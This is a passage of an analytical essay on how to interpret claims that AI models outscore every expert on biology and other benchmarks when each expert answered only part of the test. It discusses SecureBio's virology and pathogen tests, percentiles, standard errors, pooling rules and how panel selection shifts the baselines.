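# Comparing AI models with experts who each answered only part of the test

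## The claim and the incomplete data behind it

People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) often give a model and a group of human specialists the same test and compare the scores. They call the specialists' results an expert baseline. A model's score means little without one, because 50% could be poor or remarkable depending on how hard the test is. In biology, models began to score above the typical expert in 2024, and evaluators now report that some models outscore every expert who took part. In many of these reports, the baseline is incomplete because most experts answered only some of the questions. Their sets of questions differed in length and difficulty, and the group was often small. Working out what such a comparison can show is a statistical problem. Researchers in educational testing have studied similar problems for decades, because examination boards also have to compare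 people who took different tests.

In that field, an item is a question or task on a test. Below, "the expert panel" means the particular experts who took a test, not the profession they represent.

### SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5

In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that researches catastrophic biological risks, had a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's language model. SecureBio ran the newer one on four of its own tests. The model answered 52.0% of the items correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 53.2% on World Class Bio. The first three tests ask about practical laboratory work, while World Class Bio asks for free-form answers that draw on knowledge only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio placed the model in the "100th percentile" of human experts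 on all four tests, and explained that this meant the model outscored all the experts who took the test.

SecureBio notes that experts often received only a subset of the test items. In a figure caption, it adds that the model outscored every expert on World Class Bio except one, who had answered only two questions, both from the expert's own field. In the body text, SecureBio reports the 100th percentile for that test without mentioning the exception.

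Strictly counted, a model is below the 100th percentile of a panel if any member scores at least as high as it does. An expert who answered only two items, each marked right or wrong, can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so a model that scored 53.2% on the whole test outscores that expert unless both answers were right. Excluding an expert who got both right may well be sensible, since two answers are weak evidence of ability, but that choice changes "every expert" to "every expert who answered enough items", and "enough" still has to be defined.

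Other models had reached this mark before GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored the whole panel on the virology test, and earlier OpenAI models had done so on the other three. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* claims that OpenAI's next flagship model, released to a limited group of organisations in June 2026, also scored higher than any human expert on each of the four tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists SecureBio's scores for an even newer model but gives no expert percentile. By November, the weaker claim that a model beats the average or median expert held for models that anyone can download. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 13 open models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against an expert reference of 31%.

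*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides the expert averages for two of the other tests. SecureBio staff co-wrote the study, which is about whether language models help novices with biology problems. For World Class Bio, Reflection AI cites only an upper limit from SecureBio, which is that the experts' mean is below 14%.

| Test | Items | Expert mean | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
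|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 22.1% | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 32.5% | 56.2% | about 60% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31.0% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 96 | below 14% | 53.2% | about 68% | 61.6% |

The Astra scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, leave out questions the model refused to answer. That test's count of 100 items is from its July 2026 release. There is also a discrepancy in the last row. SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but the April version scored 53.2%. A model's score also depends on its version and settings.

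On every test, the gap between the models and the average expert is at least 20 percentage points, so small corrections to the data will not close it. The stronger claim about every expert is easier to overturn, because it depends on the panel's best member and on which items that person answered.

### How SecureBio built the virology baseline

SecureBio modelled two of the other three tests on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions for it from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

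To establish the baseline, SecureBio then gave each virologist a subset of these questions, tailored to the areas in which they claimed expertise. The aim was to measure how well people do on methods they consider among their strongest. This favors the experts, who might do worse on the rest of the test. It also means that the gaps in the data follow a pattern, because the questions an expert didn't answer were mostly outside their claimed expertise.

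Even so, the experts averaged only 22.1%. The scoring rule partly explains this low score. Each item on the virology, molecular biology and pathogen tests presents four to ten statements, and the test taker has to pick out all the correct ones. According to Reflection AI, an answer counts only if it matches the reference set exactly, so misjudging even one statement out of ten earns no credit. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% with ten.

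Scores from an easier version of the test should not be compared with the experts' average. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how three AI companies reported their tests. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later required the full set of correct statements, the rule the experts had worked under, o1 fell to 35% and o3 to 44%. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores, so Reed and colleagues had to add them from other publications to show whether the model had outperformed the experts.

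Under the harder rule, SecureBio reported these positions for three models in 2025:

| Model | Accuracy on the whole test | Share of the expert panel outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

For o3, SecureBio reports accuracy on the whole test but bases the percentile on matched subsets. A matched subset is the set of items that one expert answered. The evaluator scores the model again on those items to compare the two like for like, so the model has a separate accuracy for each expert as well as one for the whole test. Readers therefore can't work out the 94% percentile figure by counting the experts who scored below the model's overall accuracy of 43.8%.

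Percentiles also rise unevenly with accuracy. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose 4.0 points and the percentile rose 6. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, accuracy rose 6.2 points and the percentile rose 13. A model's percentile rises only when it outscores more experts, so the gain depends on how many experts have scores in the range it moved through. Once a model outscores every expert, its percentile can't rise further. On the virology test, GPT-5.5 with 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with about 54% are both at the 100th percentile, and a model with 90% would be too.

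AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* adds the lower figures in the range, which are 53% for GPT-4o, 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% for o1. It puts o3 at the 95th percentile, while SecureBio gives 94%. Rounding or the treatment of ties might explain the difference.

### Why experts answer only part of a test

The most obvious reason experts answer only part of a test is time. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. At that pace, one person would need 80 to 161 hours to answer all 322 virology questions, or two to four weeks of full-time work. The 200 questions of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test would take another 50 to 100 hours. If 30 virologists each finished the virology test, they would spend at least 2,400 hours in total. A language model can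 take the test ten times in a week and doesn't tire or drop out, which is why complete results for models so often appear beside partial results for people.

Quicker questions would make complete baselines cheaper, but SecureBio wanted questions that take an expert some thought and that a web search does not settle. A larger budget would also not change the fact that virologists specialise. Someone who has spent ten years on one family of techniques may have little to offer on another, so a full set of answers from that person would consist largely of guesses. It is debatable whether such guesses belong in an *expert* baseline. SecureBio avoided this problem by tailoring each subset of questions to the expert's specialty, but as a result the panel members took partly different tests.

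### The response matrix

The response matrix contains everything that an evaluator can learn from such data. It is a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each item, and each cell records whether the test taker got the item right (1), got it wrong (0) or did not attempt it (–). The invented example below has four experts, one model and eight items. The last two columns are derived from the matrix and are not part of it.

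| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Own accuracy | Model on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 50% (2 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) |
| Expert B | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (2 of 4) |
| Expert C | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (2 of 4) |
| Expert D | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | – | 100% (2 of 2) | 0% (0 of 2) |
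| Model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 62.5% (5 of 8) | |

The experts filled in only 14 of their 32 cells. The model outscored A, B and C on their matched subsets but scored lower than D, who answered two items and got both right. It therefore outscored 75% of this panel. Excluding D would raise the figure to 100% without changing anyone's answers. A and C have no item in common, so the table alone cannot show whether A is the better biologist or had easier questions.

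Outsiders rarely see the actual table of results. SecureBio reports model results only as overall summary statistics, so that developers cannot optimise for particular tasks, and it keeps some items private. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, World Class Bio and the molecular biology and pathogen tests are also non-public. These precautions are sound for a test that has to stay useful, and more so for one that touches on dangerous knowledge. But they prevent readers from rescoring a model on one expert's items or checking how the percentile changes when a single row is removed.

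### Accuracy and its standard error

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of items attempted. In an incomplete baseline, experts attempt different numbers of items, so "the experts' average" can mean several things. In the invented table, the mean of the four accuracies is 50%. The pooled accuracy, which counts all the answers together, is 6 right out of 14, or 43%. It is lower because it gives less weight to D's two right answers, which may reflect luck or knowledge. The median, the value with half the experts on either side, is 37.5%. These distinctions also matter for SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues give 31.0% as the expert mean, while Reflection AI cites SecureBio as saying that 31% exceeds the expert *median*. Both can be true if a few strong experts pull the mean up.

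An accuracy is also uncertain, and the usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error: roughly, how far the figure would typically stray if one repeated the measurement. For a test taker who answers *n* items and gets a proportion *p* right, a common approximation is

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error formula treats the items as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. For an expert who scores 22%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points on 20 items and 2.3 points on all 322. Shorter subsets therefore give noisier scores, even if their questions are equally hard.

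The margins that SecureBio printed beside GPT-5.5's scores are much narrower, at ±0.3 points on the virology test and ±0.6 on World Class Bio. SecureBio ran the tests at least ten times, and margins of this size are consistent with variation between runs on the same items. They measure how consistently the model performs on these particular questions. A different set of 322 virology questions of the same kind could easily have changed the model's score by more than the printed margin, since the formula gives a standard error of up to 2.8 points for 52.0% on 322 items. For 53.2% on the 96 items of World Class Bio, the standard error is up to about 5 points. Neither margin measures uncertainty in the experts' scores.

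### Panel percentile and population percentile

A percentile is the share of a group that a test taker outscored, so it has meaning only for a specified group. The panel percentile is the share of panel members whom the model outscored. Anyone with the response matrix and a rule for ties can calculate it, and with a panel of 20 it can only be a multiple of 5%. The population percentile is the share of all experts of the stated kind, such as all working virologists, whom the model would outscore if they took the test. We can only infer it from the panel, using assumptions about how the panel's members came to be on it and how well a handful of answers represents each of them.

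SecureBio explains that "100th percentile" refers to the experts who took the evaluation, so it is a percentile within that panel. Others who report the result tend to word it less precisely. Zhang and colleagues write that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and AI Frontiers writes that GPT-4o did better than 53 percent of experts. A reader who sees either sentence alone will probably take it as a claim about the whole profession.

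## What "better than every expert" can mean

SecureBio's statement that GPT-5.5 outperformed all the experts who took its tests could rest on two different comparisons. One compares the model with each expert on the same subset of questions, as SecureBio did for o3. The other compares the model's score on the whole test with human scores on parts of it, as Reflection AI does for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Either result can be reported as "the model beats the experts", which many readers will take to mean something stronger, such as that no specialist or team could do better.

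### Five readings

In the table below, M(S) is the share of items in a set S that the model answered correctly, and Eᵢ(S) is the same share for expert i. Sᵢ is the set of items expert i answered, T is the whole test, and Tₖ is the part of T on topic k. θ is ability, the underlying skill that a score estimates.

| Reading | Claim | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The model outscored each panel member on the items that member answered | M(Sᵢ) > Eᵢ(Sᵢ) for every i |
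| Whole-test | The model's average on the whole test exceeds each member's average on a part of it | M(T) > Eᵢ(Sᵢ) for every i |
| Profession | The model's ability exceeds that of nearly all experts in the profession, say 99% | θ of the model > θ of expert j, for at least 99% of all experts j |
| Specialist | On every topic, the model beats the best specialist in that topic | M(Tₖ) > the highest Eᵢ(Tₖ), for every k |
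| Pooled | The model beats the panel working together or pooling its answers | M(T) > P(T), where P(T) is the pooled score |

"Best specialist" could mean the best on the panel or the best in the world. The notation covers only the panel, since an evaluator has no scores for anyone else. The pooled reading needs a rule for turning many answers into one. Panel members might discuss each question, take a majority vote, or hand the question to whoever knows the topic best. An evaluator can also count a question as solved if any member got it right. That rule is generous, because a real team would still have to recognise which of its answers was right.

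### A small example

Suppose three experts and a model answer the same eight questions, four on topic X and four on topic Y.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Expert B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Expert C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

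The model outscored each expert, so the matched reading is true. The specialist reading is false, because A got all four X questions right and B got all four Y questions right, while the model got three of each. The pooled reading is also false, because the experts would score 8 out of 8 if they passed every X question to A and every Y question to B, while the model scored 6. With a majority vote, the experts would score only 5, less than the model, because only the specialist knew the answer on X4, Y3 and Y4.

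The readings differ in this table because A's weak answers on Y lower A's overall score and hide how good A is on X. Missing data isn't the cause, since every cell is filled. Tailored subsets reduce this problem. If the evaluator had given A only the X questions and B only the Y questions, the model would have lost to both. Beating every expert on tailored subsets, like the ones SecureBio gave its virologists, is therefore better evidence for the specialist reading than beating every expert on a general test.

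GPT-5.5 outscored all but one expert on World Class Bio. That expert answered only two questions, both in their own field, which is the comparison the specialist reading requires. Two answers are too few to refute that reading, but excluding them leaves one fewer specialist to test it against.

### Which readings imply which

When every expert has answered every question, the matched and whole-test readings are identical. A model that beats the best specialist on every topic also beats a panel that sends each question to its specialist, because the total score is the sum of the topic scores. A model that beats such a panel also beats every member, because no member can outscore the panel. Neither implication holds in reverse. In the example, the model beats every member but loses to the panel. A model can also beat the panel without beating the best specialist on every topic, by winning one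 topic by a wide margin and narrowly losing another.

Other pooling rules give different results. If a question counts as solved when any member solves it, a model can beat every specialist and still lose to the pool. For example, two experts who each solve a different half of a topic's questions score 50% apiece and 100% together. Under majority voting, a model that beats the panel may still lose to the panel's best member, because the others can outvote that member's correct answers.

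When an expert leaves some questions unanswered, the matched and whole-test readings can give opposite results. If an expert answers only the harder half of a test and gets 40% right, a model that scores 30% on that half and 70% on the other averages 50%, so it wins on the whole-test reading but loses on the matched one. The reverse can happen if the expert answers only the easier half and gets 60% right. A model that scores 70% on that half and 30% on the other also averages 50%, so it wins on the matched reading but loses on the whole-test one.

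The profession reading is a claim about the population percentile, so no panel result implies it. It doesn't guarantee the panel results either, because "nearly all" allows exceptions, one of whom may be on the panel, and even an expert weaker than the model can outscore it on a handful of questions.

### The median expert, the best expert and the pool

The human score to beat can be the median individual's, the best individual's or the pool's, and these can differ widely on a single test. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. The average team solved 19% and the best 26%, while the pool, credited with every problem that at least one team solved, reached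 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, solved 22%, which beat the average team but not the best team or the pool. These gaps amount to only a few problems, since the model solved five, the best team six and the pool eight.

The median describes a typical expert, and one unusual panel member hardly moves it. The best score depends on a single person, who may have been lucky. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI with people across ten mental faculties to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). They distinguish a system above the human median on all ten from one at the 99th percentile on all ten. They add that beating the highest human score would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

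In forecasting, the usual standard is the combined predictions of many experts. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies define "superforecaster-level" by this standard. In one such study, each participant answered 20 randomly chosen questions out of 200, and the researchers combined the answers before comparing them with models. This also meant the participants could cover the whole test between them.

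A pool beats its members only if they make different mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on 15 experts who predicted which version of a web page had won in real trials. Their individual answers were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases, so pooling gained nothing. The experts tended to agree with one another, with a correlation ρ of 0.54 between their judgments. A standard formula for the number of independent judges to which *n* correlated ones are equivalent is

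*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 15 experts this gives about 1.8.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, no model can outscore the pooled experts. SecureBio explains that each answer key records the consensus of a few virologists, so together those virologists would score 100% on the questions they settled. SecureBio interprets the models' lead as skill at finding the expert consensus, which was harder for individual experts than SecureBio had expected.

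Benchmark authors have not always distinguished between these standards. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which models had largely overtaken people. The human score on one task, 80%, was an average over individuals, while the score on another, 93.6%, came from majority votes among five people. A model that scored above the human baseline had therefore beaten the average person on the first task and a five-person majority vote on the second. The people had also answered only a fraction of most tasks, as little as 3%, while the models answered everything. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing individual answers so that others can work out the best and worst human scores.

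### Repeated attempts

A model can take the same test many times, and its average attempt may differ greatly from its best. If it solves a question with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.2 and eight attempts, that is 83%. Real gains are smaller because models tend to fail on the same questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% with one attempt to 39% with four and 46% with 32. A further 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems solved none of them.

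Counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeds is like counting it as solved if any panel member succeeds. Epoch AI acknowledges that its competition was unbalanced, since the pooled human figure gave people up to eight tries at a problem and the model had one. It would be fairer to compare one attempt with one person, or eight attempts with eight people. SecureBio averages ten or more runs, which makes the model's score less noisy without giving it extra chances. Taking the best run would be harder to justify for laboratory advice than for mathematics. A mathematician can often check which of ten solutions is right, but a biologist with ten suggestions for rescuing an experiment may have to try them in turn.

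### TasteVal and the best attempt on each task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with the best human attempt on each of eight AI research tasks. The tasks test how well a person or model designs experiments and learns from the results. Participants describe the experiments they want, and the same coding agent carries them out for everyone, so programming skill matters less. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who each made one attempt at one task, and every task had at least two experts.

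Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, and excluding that task for everyone gives 2.25. Its advantage in final results, regardless of time, was smaller. Measured from a deliberately naive solution, it got 1.14 times as far as the best experts (interval 1.01 to 1.31).

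A baseline made of the best attempt on each task resembles a panel that gives each task to its strongest member, chosen after the results are in. The 2.3 therefore supports a form of the pooled reading, although the experts never worked together and "strongest" means the best of about three people. It does not establish the specialist reading, which requires a win on every task. The 2.3 is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the results and taking a root, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. A model eight times as efficient as the best expert on two tasks and a fifth as efficient on a third would also average 2.3. The average does not establish the matched reading either, because each expert attempted only one task, so beating every expert on their own task would also require a win on every task.

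The rules for counting attempts favour the humans. Opus 5.5's score on each task is the average of its six runs, while the experts' score is their best run. The advantage is larger when cost is considered, since an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, about as much as 32 runs of the model.

*TasteVal* also leaves out choosing which problem to study, and models can be strong on one part of research but weak on another. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

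### Whether the strict readings ask too much

One could object that the specialist and pooled readings hold models to a standard that no human meets. No virologist beats the best specialist in every branch of virology, but virologists still count as experts. Some definitions set a lower bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scale with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, followed by "exceeding all humans". At the strict end, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines the specialist and pooled readings by reserving the word "superintelligence" for systems that, among other things, beat groups of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin.

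The objection holds only for the weaker claim that a model performs at expert level, for which a median expert is a fair comparison. Hardly any human expert would claim to be "better than every expert", and anyone who claims this of a model should expect a harder test.

Which reading someone needs depends on how they will use the model. A comparison to the median expert is enough for a student who would otherwise ask whichever virologist is nearby. The head of a laboratory who wants to stop consulting outside specialists needs the specialist reading, but only for the topics the laboratory works on. A team deciding whether to let a model overrule its joint judgment needs the pooled reading. People in laboratories often pool their judgment too. In SecureBio's account of the virology test, a virologist recalls taking failed experiments to several colleagues during a PhD, whereas the experts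 in the baseline could not consult anyone.

Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to define the comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that defining AGI as "exceeding humans" leaves the claimant to specify which tests to use, how to combine the scores and what counts as success. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to justify a human summary score that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. A developer who compared a model's average score with the best expert's would have to explain that choice.

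## How the choice of experts, questions and conditions moves the baseline

Any human score used as a baseline depends on which experts took the test, what rules they worked under, and which questions remained after editing. Changing any of these changes the human score, even though the model is the same. Some choices lower the experts' score, which makes the model look better by comparison, and others raise it. Most baselines include both kinds.

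### Who joins the panel

For the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio recruited virologists who had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. It found some of them by email and others by talking to dozens of virologists at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. SecureBio gives these experience figures for the people who wrote the questions, but the baseline panel probably overlapped with that group. Zhang and colleagues specify that the experts had not seen a question before they answered it, and they would have had little reason to specify this if none of the experts had helped write the test.

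Six years into research, a typical virologist is finishing a doctorate or in their first job after it. That fits SecureBio's later description of its human scores as coming from "PhD-level experts". These experts are qualified, but SecureBio has more experienced people on its own staff. The three PhDs it used for open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5 had an average of 12 years of laboratory experience each.

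Whether a modest entry requirement makes the baseline too low depends on which experts the claim is about. Doctoral students and recent graduates do much of the bench work in virology, so a panel with six years' experience may represent working virologists quite well, but it represents leading specialists badly. The mismatch is probably worst on World Class Bio, where only a handful of people are expected to know the answer to a given question. The panel's average of below 14% is roughly what to expect from good biologists who mostly do not belong to that handful, and outscoring them is weak evidence that a model would outscore those who do.

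Experts who meet the requirement must also agree to take part, and leading specialists may be less likely to. The head of a large laboratory has little spare time, cares less about a fee than a doctoral student does, and may not want to be scored on a test where a machine could do better. Suppose there are 1,000 virologists, 50 of them leading specialists, and that 2% of the leaders accept an invitation, compared with 10% of everyone else. The volunteers would be one leader and 95 others, so leaders would make up about 1% of the volunteers but 5% of the profession. Sending more invitations on the same terms would not change those proportions.

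Senior researchers may not be the most skilled at the bench, though. A professor who has not run an experiment for ten years may troubleshoot it worse than a postdoctoral researcher who ran it last month. People who expect to do badly may also decline, which would raise the panel's average, so it is hard to tell which way volunteering moves the average. The panel's best score, however, can only fall or stay the same when people decline. When a strong candidate declines, it becomes easier to claim that a model beat every expert.

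SecureBio's tailored subsets push in the experts' favour, although letting people choose their topics also creates a missing-data problem.

### Pay and effort

A panel member who could have answered a question may still get it wrong for lack of effort. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this is to rule out. It tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors who debate a case. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of difficult diagnoses published for teaching. The person or system being tested sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second model, which has the case file, supplies the findings.

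For the baseline, Microsoft recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each saw the cases in a random order, and on average they completed 36 of the 56. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best of them reached 41%. MAI-DxO scored between 79.9% and 85.5% in its stronger configurations.

The physicians spent only 11.8 minutes on a case, although they had no time limit. Microsoft had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which gave them a reason to work quickly. Most would presumably have thought for longer about a real patient who had baffled other doctors. They still worked with some care, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests per case on average. But physicians with higher testing costs tended to be more accurate. This may mean that more thorough work would have raised the scores, or only that better physicians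 order more tests.

How an evaluator pays people also affects their effort. A fixed fee per question rewards fast answers, while an hourly rate gives people no reason to hurry but no financial reason to push through a difficult problem either. A bonus for right answers rewards persistence, but also cheating, such as quietly asking a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues paid the novices who answered the written questions in their biology study $28 an hour, in most cases with no bonus for performance, and argue that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason, apart from conscience and interest, to keep working on a question they had been stuck on for an hour.

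Experts score lower when they don't try hard, whereas a model doesn't put in less effort by its hundredth question. An evaluator can reduce this difference by paying experts to work seriously, but that gets expensive, as with the $9,000 expert attempts in *TasteVal*.

### Time, references and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues compared novices with SecureBio's experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from colleagues or language models. The ten novices, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered questions from the same tests. They had more time, with up to 90 minutes per question on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests and up to six hours on World Class Bio. Each novice alternated between answering with access to several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and answering with only the internet.

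| Test | Novices, internet only | Experts, internet only | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per question | up to 90 min | 15–30 min | up to 90 min | |
| Virology | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% | – |
| Human pathogen | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology | – | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% |

The model score for the pathogen test is an average over several models, while the score for molecular biology appears to come from the best model. For virology, SecureBio's score of 43.8% for o3 gives an idea of how well a model of that period could do alone.

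Novices with AI outscored the experts on virology and on human pathogens, but the novices had three to six times as long per question. The question sets also differed. Zhang and colleagues used 60 of the 322 virology questions, with two novices answering each, while every expert had a tailored subset. The study was designed to compare novices with and without AI, and those two groups had the same time limits. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of time in the comparison with experts would also require experts who had 90 minutes.

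The novices without AI barely improved with more time, which suggests that extra searching helps little on questions chosen to resist a web search. Experts may have gained more from the extra hour, though, because they know better what to look for and can judge what they find. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the 5.5-point lead that AI-assisted novices had on the virology test. It matters much less for GPT-5.5's lead, because its score of 52.0% is well over twice the experts' average.

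The ban on language models is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model adds to human knowledge, but it makes the baseline less like a laboratory in 2026, where a virologist can ask a model for help. An expert with AI might not score as high as the model alone. On the molecular biology test, novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%, about half of what a model scored on its own. An expert would presumably recognise good advice more often, but the scores in the other columns aren't enough to work out how well an expert with AI would do.

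Microsoft's work on diagnosis shows how conditions can change a human score. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues barred physicians from using search engines and other online medical sources, with good reason, since a search could have turned up the published diagnosis. They also acknowledge that doctors normally use such sources and consult colleagues. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a further study, published in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study included physicians who could use textbooks and online references, as well as a second set of cases from emergency departments.

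| Study and cases | Physicians | MAI-DxO | MAI-DxO's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% to 85.5% | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

If the two groups of physicians in the 2026 study were otherwise alike, access to references raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. The choice of cases also matters. The journal cases are meant to be hard, while the emergency cases are more typical of hospital practice. Physicians did better on the emergency cases than on the journal cases, and MAI-DxO did slightly worse. Depending on which results are compared, MAI-DxO was four times or 1.7 times as accurate as the physicians.

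MAI-DxO is at least 33 points ahead of the average physician in every row, so it beats the average despite all these changes. Whether it beats the best physician is less certain. In 2025 the best of the 21 physicians was about twice as accurate as the average. If that ratio held in the later study, the best physician would score roughly 74% on the journal cases with references, below MAI-DxO's 83%, but 94% on the emergency cases, well above MAI-DxO's 80%. This projection is crude, because a top performer's lead tends to shrink as a test gets easier, but it shows why a large lead over the average doesn't settle whether anyone on the panel did better.

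Microsoft's choice of doctors also lowered the baseline. The 2025 panel consisted of 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, who would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues write that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with a hospital's whole team. EconoTimes notes that the later study made no such comparison.

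Conditions can differ on the model's side too. Microsoft scored its AI systems on all 304 journal cases but the physicians only on the most recent 56. This mismatch probably understated the AI's lead, because the systems tended to do better on the recent cases. They did so even though most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, while the models could have memorised older ones.

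### Filtering out what non-experts can answer

SecureBio removed virology questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, aiming to keep those that need practical experience. It says the resulting test covers the problems where virologists think a person is most likely to fail without experienced guidance.

A filter like this lowers everyone's score, including the experts', because it removes questions they would have found easy. It can also widen the gap between experts and a model. Suppose a draft test has 500 questions, 150 of which can be answered with a search. The experts and the model both get 90% of those 150 right. On the other 350, the experts get 22% and the model gets 52%.

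| | Experts | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions | 42% | 63% | 21 points |
| The 350 left after filtering | 22% | 52% | 30 points |

The filter has removed the questions on which the two sides were equal, without changing what anyone knows. The filtered test better shows who can solve hard problems, but it is a poor guide to how often a virologist would be right in an ordinary week, when many questions are routine.

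The filter affects the novices' score even more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with a web search got 5.1% on the virology test. SecureBio had kept those questions partly because other non-experts with a web search had failed to answer them, so a very low score was to be expected. The figure fairly describes how novices do on this test, but it underestimates the share of practical virology problems that a layperson can solve online. The low baseline also inflates multiples, so the more than fivefold increase from 5.1% to 27.7% would be smaller on a test that still had its searchable questions.

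SecureBio excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology from the virology test, along with a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous. A percentile on the test therefore covers troubleshooting only within the methods SecureBio chose, and does not reflect whether experts are stronger or weaker in the excluded areas.

### Sorting questions by the experts' own answers

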